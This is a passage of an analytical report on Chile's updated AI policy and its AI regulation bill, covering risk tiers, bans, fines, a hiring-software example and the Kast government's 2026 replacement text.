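The plan has 177 measures. Ministries had promised to finish about a hundred of them by 2026, under Boric, and these are the "more than 100 actions" mentioned in some of the publicity. Fourteen ministries were to report on progress every six months. The education ministry would revise the curriculum from preschool upwards, the economy ministry would offer courses to small businesses, and the health ministry would set ethical rules for publishing medical databases. The culture ministry would study how AI affects the arts, creative industries and heritage.

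In its account of the policy in the handover report, the ministry does not say how many of the plan's hundred items were completed, which is a strange omission for a plan with half-yearly reporting. It describes institutions and documents instead. The network of officials responsible for AI grew to 18 ministries and services, and a council of ministers for AI first met in 2025. A programme for municipalities trained local governments in responsible use, and the ministry set up a website to report on the plan.

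The first achievement it lists is a circular and guide on using AI in public services, the Chilean state's first common guidelines on the subject. They cover transparency, explainability, personal data and discrimination, filling a gap the ministry had found in the 2021 policy. But the April 2024 decree already lists a circular on AI in the state among the actions taken since 2021. If this is the same circular, as seems likely, it dates from Boric's term but did not result from the updated policy.

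The ministry calls the network of officials a "permanent mechanism", but it also urges the next government to formalise the network so that it depends less on informal arrangements. It recommends a new action plan for 2026–2028 with better measures of preparedness, and closer links between the policy and the country's new supercomputing centres.

The 2026 index found that only Brazil and Colombia had budgets for carrying out their national AI strategies, according to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026). Chile therefore ranked first in the region without a dedicated budget for its strategy. Corvalán (2026), in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*, reported that Chile still lagged well behind the European and Asian countries it was compared with in infrastructure, research and adoption. The index's first edition had pointed to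 the lack of computing power three years earlier.

As far as is known, José Antonio Kast's government, which took office in March 2026, has not repealed or replaced the policy. Its science minister, Ximena Lincolao, announced six priorities for 2026–2030 in August. *Ministerio de Ciencia fija seis ejes para 2026-2030* (Arriaza, 2026) quotes her as saying that Chile "cannot limit itself to consuming artificial intelligence" and must also create with it, which is mostly what the 2024 policy's second axis is about. She disagrees with the previous government over regulation. According to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), she planned to replace the whole text of Boric's AI bill, which was the main way of giving the policy's third axis legal force. The policy could remain in place until 2031 and still lose much of what the 2024 update added if ministries stop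 working on it.

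## Chile's AI bill, from 2024 to the Senate in 2026

The updated policy could guide ministries but not bind companies, and its third axis called for a law that would bind them. A group of deputies had already introduced a bill in April 2023, six months before the governments meeting in Santiago agreed to study new legal frameworks. *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, by the deputy Tomás Lagomarsino (2023), was based on the European Union's proposed AI law but went well beyond it. Anyone who wanted to develop, sell, distribute or use an AI system in Chile would have needed permission from a new National AI Commission, whose unpaid members would have had 60 days to answer each application. Permission would have expired after five years. The bill defined AI to include ordinary statistical methods and users to include any person, so read literally, it required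 people to get permission before using ChatGPT. Most breaches carried a fine of 200 monthly tax units (UTM), now about US$14,000, but using a banned system carried a prison sentence.

President Boric sent Congress the government's own bill on 7 May 2024, with 11 ministries as sponsors. The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024) contains his reasons and the bill's text. The bill kept the European idea of risk-based regulation, with rules that get stricter as the possible harm grows, but dropped the permits. Congress then merged the two bills. The merged bill mostly follows the government's text, which Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025) analyse in *Ley de inteligencia artificial* for the Catholic University of Chile.

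It is unclear whether Gainza worked on the bill or defended it, in Congress or in public. The president's message does not name the drafters. She probably had some part in preparing the bill, because her undersecretariat would have supplied its advisory council with staff and resources. She had left office by the time the Chamber of Deputies approved the text.

### The rules in the 2024 bill

The bill applies to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to implementers, who use them for anything other than private purposes. Public bodies can be either. Foreign companies have to comply if somebody uses their system's output in Chile. The bill exempts research and testing before release, most open-source components, and defence systems, which the defence ministry would name in a confidential list.

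The bill sorts uses of AI into four levels.

| Risk level | What it covers | Consequence | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Seven listed uses | Ban | 20,000 UTM |
| High | Significant risk to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers' rights | Seven sets of duties | 10,000 UTM |
| Limited | Minor risk of manipulation, deception or error when people interact with the system | People should know they are dealing with a machine | 5,000 UTM |
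| No evident risk | Everything else | General principles only | None |

20,000 UTM is about 1.46 billion pesos, or US$1.4 million, at early December 2026 values. A fine that size could ruin a Chilean start-up but would be trivial for the largest technology companies. The data protection agency would have to consider a company's size and sales when setting a fine, but could not exceed the ceiling.

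Two of the seven bans cover manipulation. One applies to techniques that people cannot perceive and that lead them to harm themselves, and the other to systems that exploit weaknesses such as age, poverty or disability. The other five bans cover social scoring, sorting people by sensitive biometric data in ways that harm them, and collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. They also cover inferring emotions in workplaces, schools, criminal justice and border control, and identifying people remotely in public places in real time.

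This last ban covers the use of facial recognition that Gainza had warned about, but police and prosecutors could still use real-time identification to prevent, investigate or punish all but the most minor offences, and the clause does not require a court order. The deputies' 2023 bill required a court order and allowed only the two national police forces to use such systems. The government's version would mainly stop private users, such as a shopping centre that wanted to identify its visitors.

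High-risk systems are legal if they meet seven sets of duties. Their risks must be assessed and reduced throughout their life, and their training data must suit their purpose. They need intelligible documentation and logs of what they do. Their operators must be able to understand them reasonably well, and trained people must be able to supervise them. They must also be accurate, robust and secure. If a system falls short, its operator must immediately switch it off, withdraw it or recall it. The deputies had gone further and wanted every high-risk system to have a shutdown button.

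The Ministry of Science, rather than Congress, would set the list of high-risk systems. An advisory council of officials, academics, industry representatives and civil-society groups would propose the list, and the ministry would issue it as a regulation within a year of the law's publication. The government could then update the list without a new law, but legislators have to vote on the bill before they know whom its heaviest duties will affect. A transitional clause seems intended to suspend those duties until the list exists, but it mistakenly refers to the article on fines.

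The data protection agency would enforce these rules. It could demand information, hear complaints and impose fines, and would have six months to finish each case. Companies could try out new systems in "controlled test spaces" run by public bodies, with priority for small firms. A company that kept to an agreed plan in good faith would not have to pay fines, but it would still be liable for any damage it caused.

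The bill does little about the risks of the most capable models. The EU's law has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, and presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The Chilean drafters copied the EU's four risk levels but not that chapter. They included a principle that humans must be able to control AI systems adequately. However, the agency could fine companies only for breaking the bans, the high-risk duties or the transparency rule, so violating the principle would carry no penalty for systems outside the high-risk list.

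### A hiring program under the rules

Suppose a retailer in Santiago buys an American program that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Under the bill, the program is an AI system because it infers a ranking from the information it receives. The retailer is an implementer, and the American company that sells the program is a provider, which has to comply because the retailer uses the ranking in Chile.

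Ranking CVs is not on the list of banned uses, but some features added to CV-ranking software could be illegal. A program that judged applicants' emotions from a video interview would probably break the ban on inferring emotions in workplaces, although a lawyer might argue that applicants are not yet in a workplace. Personality tests are a harder case because the social scoring ban covers systems that classify people by personality traits if the score leads to harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment. Being turned down for a job over a low score is arguably harmful treatment, so on a strict reading the bill bans a common kind of hiring test, which the drafters probably did not intend.

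If no ban applies, the rules for the program depend on whether the ministry lists hiring software as high-risk. The deputies' bill had named it as high-risk, but the government left the question to the regulation. The ministry would probably include it, since discrimination in hiring is an obvious threat to fundamental rights. If it did not, the program might not be subject to any specific duties.

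Once the program is on the list, its training data must suit its purpose. If it learned from the retailer's past decisions, and the retailer had mostly hired men, somebody should notice at this stage. The retailer also needs a trained person who can supervise the rankings, and must keep monitoring the program while using it. But the agency could not fine the retailer for neglecting the monitoring, because the bill does not list that failure as a breach.

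If the program ranks women lower anyway, an applicant who suspects this can complain to the agency, which can demand the companies' records. If the agency finds a breach of the high-risk duties, it can fine the company responsible up to 10,000 UTM, about US$710,000. The applicant can also sue for damages. The president's message describes this as a claim based on fault, so an unfair ranking alone would not be enough to win the case.

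### The Chamber's version and the criticisms

The Chamber's science committee heard more than 35 people and organisations in 2023 and 2024, and the government submitted amendments five times. The version that reached the Senate has 18 permanent articles, down from 31. The deputies kept the risk classification, the support for innovation and the fines, but removed the advisory council that was to propose the high-risk list. A new passage in the first article commits the state to promoting AI and the infrastructure it needs. Amunátegui and colleagues object that the rest of the text does not explain how the state would do this.

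The first formal opinion came from the Supreme Court (Corte Suprema), which Congress has to consult on bills that affect the courts. In the *Informe de proyecto de ley que “Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial”* (2024), the judges considered only the bill's procedural rules and mostly approved of them. They noted that Chile already has about 100 procedures for challenging administrative decisions, and wanted the bill's procedure to match their standard model. They recommended letting claimants correct defective claims and making the rule on appeals clearer, and they supported the fast civil procedure for damages. They did not assess the bans or the risk levels, so the report does not endorse the bill's approach.

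In the Catholic University's analysis, published in December 2025, Amunátegui and colleagues reject that approach altogether and compare a general law on AI to a general law on electricity. They argue that the danger lies in what people do with the technology, and that a customer-service chatbot raises different legal questions from a system that assists in surgery. They would amend the laws for each sector, leave supervision to the existing regulators, and replace the risk categories with technical standards for building models.

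The comparison with electricity is weaker than it sounds, because the bill also classifies uses and would treat the two chatbots differently. A sector-by-sector approach can also leave gaps like those Felipe Tobar complained about at the August 2023 seminar. The objection is stronger against the bill's treatment of general-purpose models. Several high-risk duties depend on a system's intended purpose, but a model that can draft contracts, give medical advice and rank CVs has several purposes.

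Industry made some of the same points to the Chamber. Amazon thought the definitions of high and unacceptable risk were too broad, and that the bill overlapped with existing law. ALAI, a regional association of internet companies, warned of administrative burdens and legal uncertainty. The problem with personality tests suggests that Amazon was right about the definitions, though both speak for companies that would have to comply. The Council for Transparency, the public body that oversees access to government information, said the transparency provisions were insufficient and some restrictions on systems already in use were unnecessary. Another critic noted that the data protection agency would get broad new powers without a clear increase in its budget. This may be the most damaging of these criticisms, because without money for enforcement, the law would burden the companies that obey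 it and do little about the rest.

### The copyright exception

The 2024 bill also contained a copyright exception for data analysis. Article 31 would have let anyone copy, adapt or distribute a lawfully published work without permission or payment, but only for the statistical analysis of large amounts of text, sound or images. The use could not be a "disguised exploitation" of the work. The government said it intended the exception to cover AI training. The preamble of the deputies' 2023 bill had included a promise to protect artists and intellectual property, but the only article that mentioned intellectual property dealt with confidentiality during the permit procedure.

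Without such an exception, a Chilean developer might have to negotiate with thousands of rights holders before training a model. But the exception would also let companies train models on authors' work without paying them, an issue Gainza did not discuss in her 2025 article. The limit on disguised exploitation might help some authors, but the bill does not define the term, so a court would have to decide whether it covers a model that imitates a living novelist.

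The dispute has since moved to the *megarreforma*, the Kast government's wide-ranging economic reform bill. On 20 May 2026 Congress rejected a similar clause, and in July the finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, promised a "third version". El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026) reported serious doubts in the Senate's finance committee about whether the article belonged in the bill. Boric's and Kast's governments disagree about most AI regulation, but both have wanted some form of this exception.

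### The Kast government's replacement

Lincolao, Kast's science minister, set out her plan to replace the bill in August 2026. She called Boric's text "incongruous" and objected that it followed European law in focusing on prevention and prohibitions, according to T13. She looked instead to the United States and Singapore, which she saw as encouraging investment and innovation.

Lincolao explained her reasoning in October. She told Gómez (2026), in *Ximena Lincolao*, that innovation versus safety was a false dilemma, and that the debate needed a different tone because "fear paralyses". She accepted that AI would raise unemployment and proposed training in response. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported that her version of the bill would have no risk categories and would allow development, testing and experimentation at every level. She argued that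 a country should do more than observe.

Officials in the finance ministry, the president's advisory team and the ministry that handles relations with Congress raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to her draft, according to Cooperativa's *“Pasada de máquina” de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). The most expensive proposal was 100% accelerated depreciation for technology firms, a tax break that lets them deduct the cost of equipment much sooner than usual.

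The replacement had still not arrived in early November, when a Senate committee unanimously approved the existing bill in general, meaning that it agreed to legislate but had yet to debate the individual articles. The Senate described the aim as a rule proportional to each technology's context and actual impact, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026). This is similar to the reasoning behind the risk levels that Lincolao wanted to remove.

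The government filed its amendment on 4 December 2026. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes a framework law that lets people develop and use AI without prior authorisation, focuses on the state's own use of AI, and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws. Lincolao said it "enshrines the freedom to innovate". The government left copyright and the tax incentives for Congress to debate, which suggests the finance ministry's objections had some effect.

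The replacement does not require prior authorisation, but neither did Boric's bill. Only the deputies' 2023 bill did. Removing the risk levels and the dedicated fines matters far more. Under the replacement, the retailer in Santiago would have no special duties for its hiring program, and a rejected applicant would have to rely on labour, consumer and data protection law.

Lincolao's strongest argument is that the cost of heavy legal duties could keep foreign products out of Chile, a small market that builds few AI systems, and fall hardest on local start-ups. Existing laws also already punish much of the harm that people could do with AI. The best argument for Boric's bill is that an applicant who sues for discrimination under existing law has little chance of proving it unless somebody had to keep logs and documentation before the dispute began. Even Amunátegui and colleagues, who dislike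 the bill, think a general law should concentrate on securing evidence for the courts. Corvalán (2026), in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, reported a similar concern among experts, who said the challenge was to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

Both approaches also depend on the data protection law that Congress passed in 2024, which creates the agency that was to enforce Boric's bill. The law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but there is a proposal to delay it. A delay would leave no one to impose fines for breaching the bans and duties in Boric's bill. It would affect Lincolao's version less, because the courts and other regulators could still apply existing laws, but one of the most relevant laws would not yet be in effect. A delay would also weaken the comparison with Singapore, which has no general AI law but has data protection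 rules.

The Senate can still amend or reject the replacement. If it adopts the new text, the bill goes back to the Chamber of Deputies, which approved the risk-based version.
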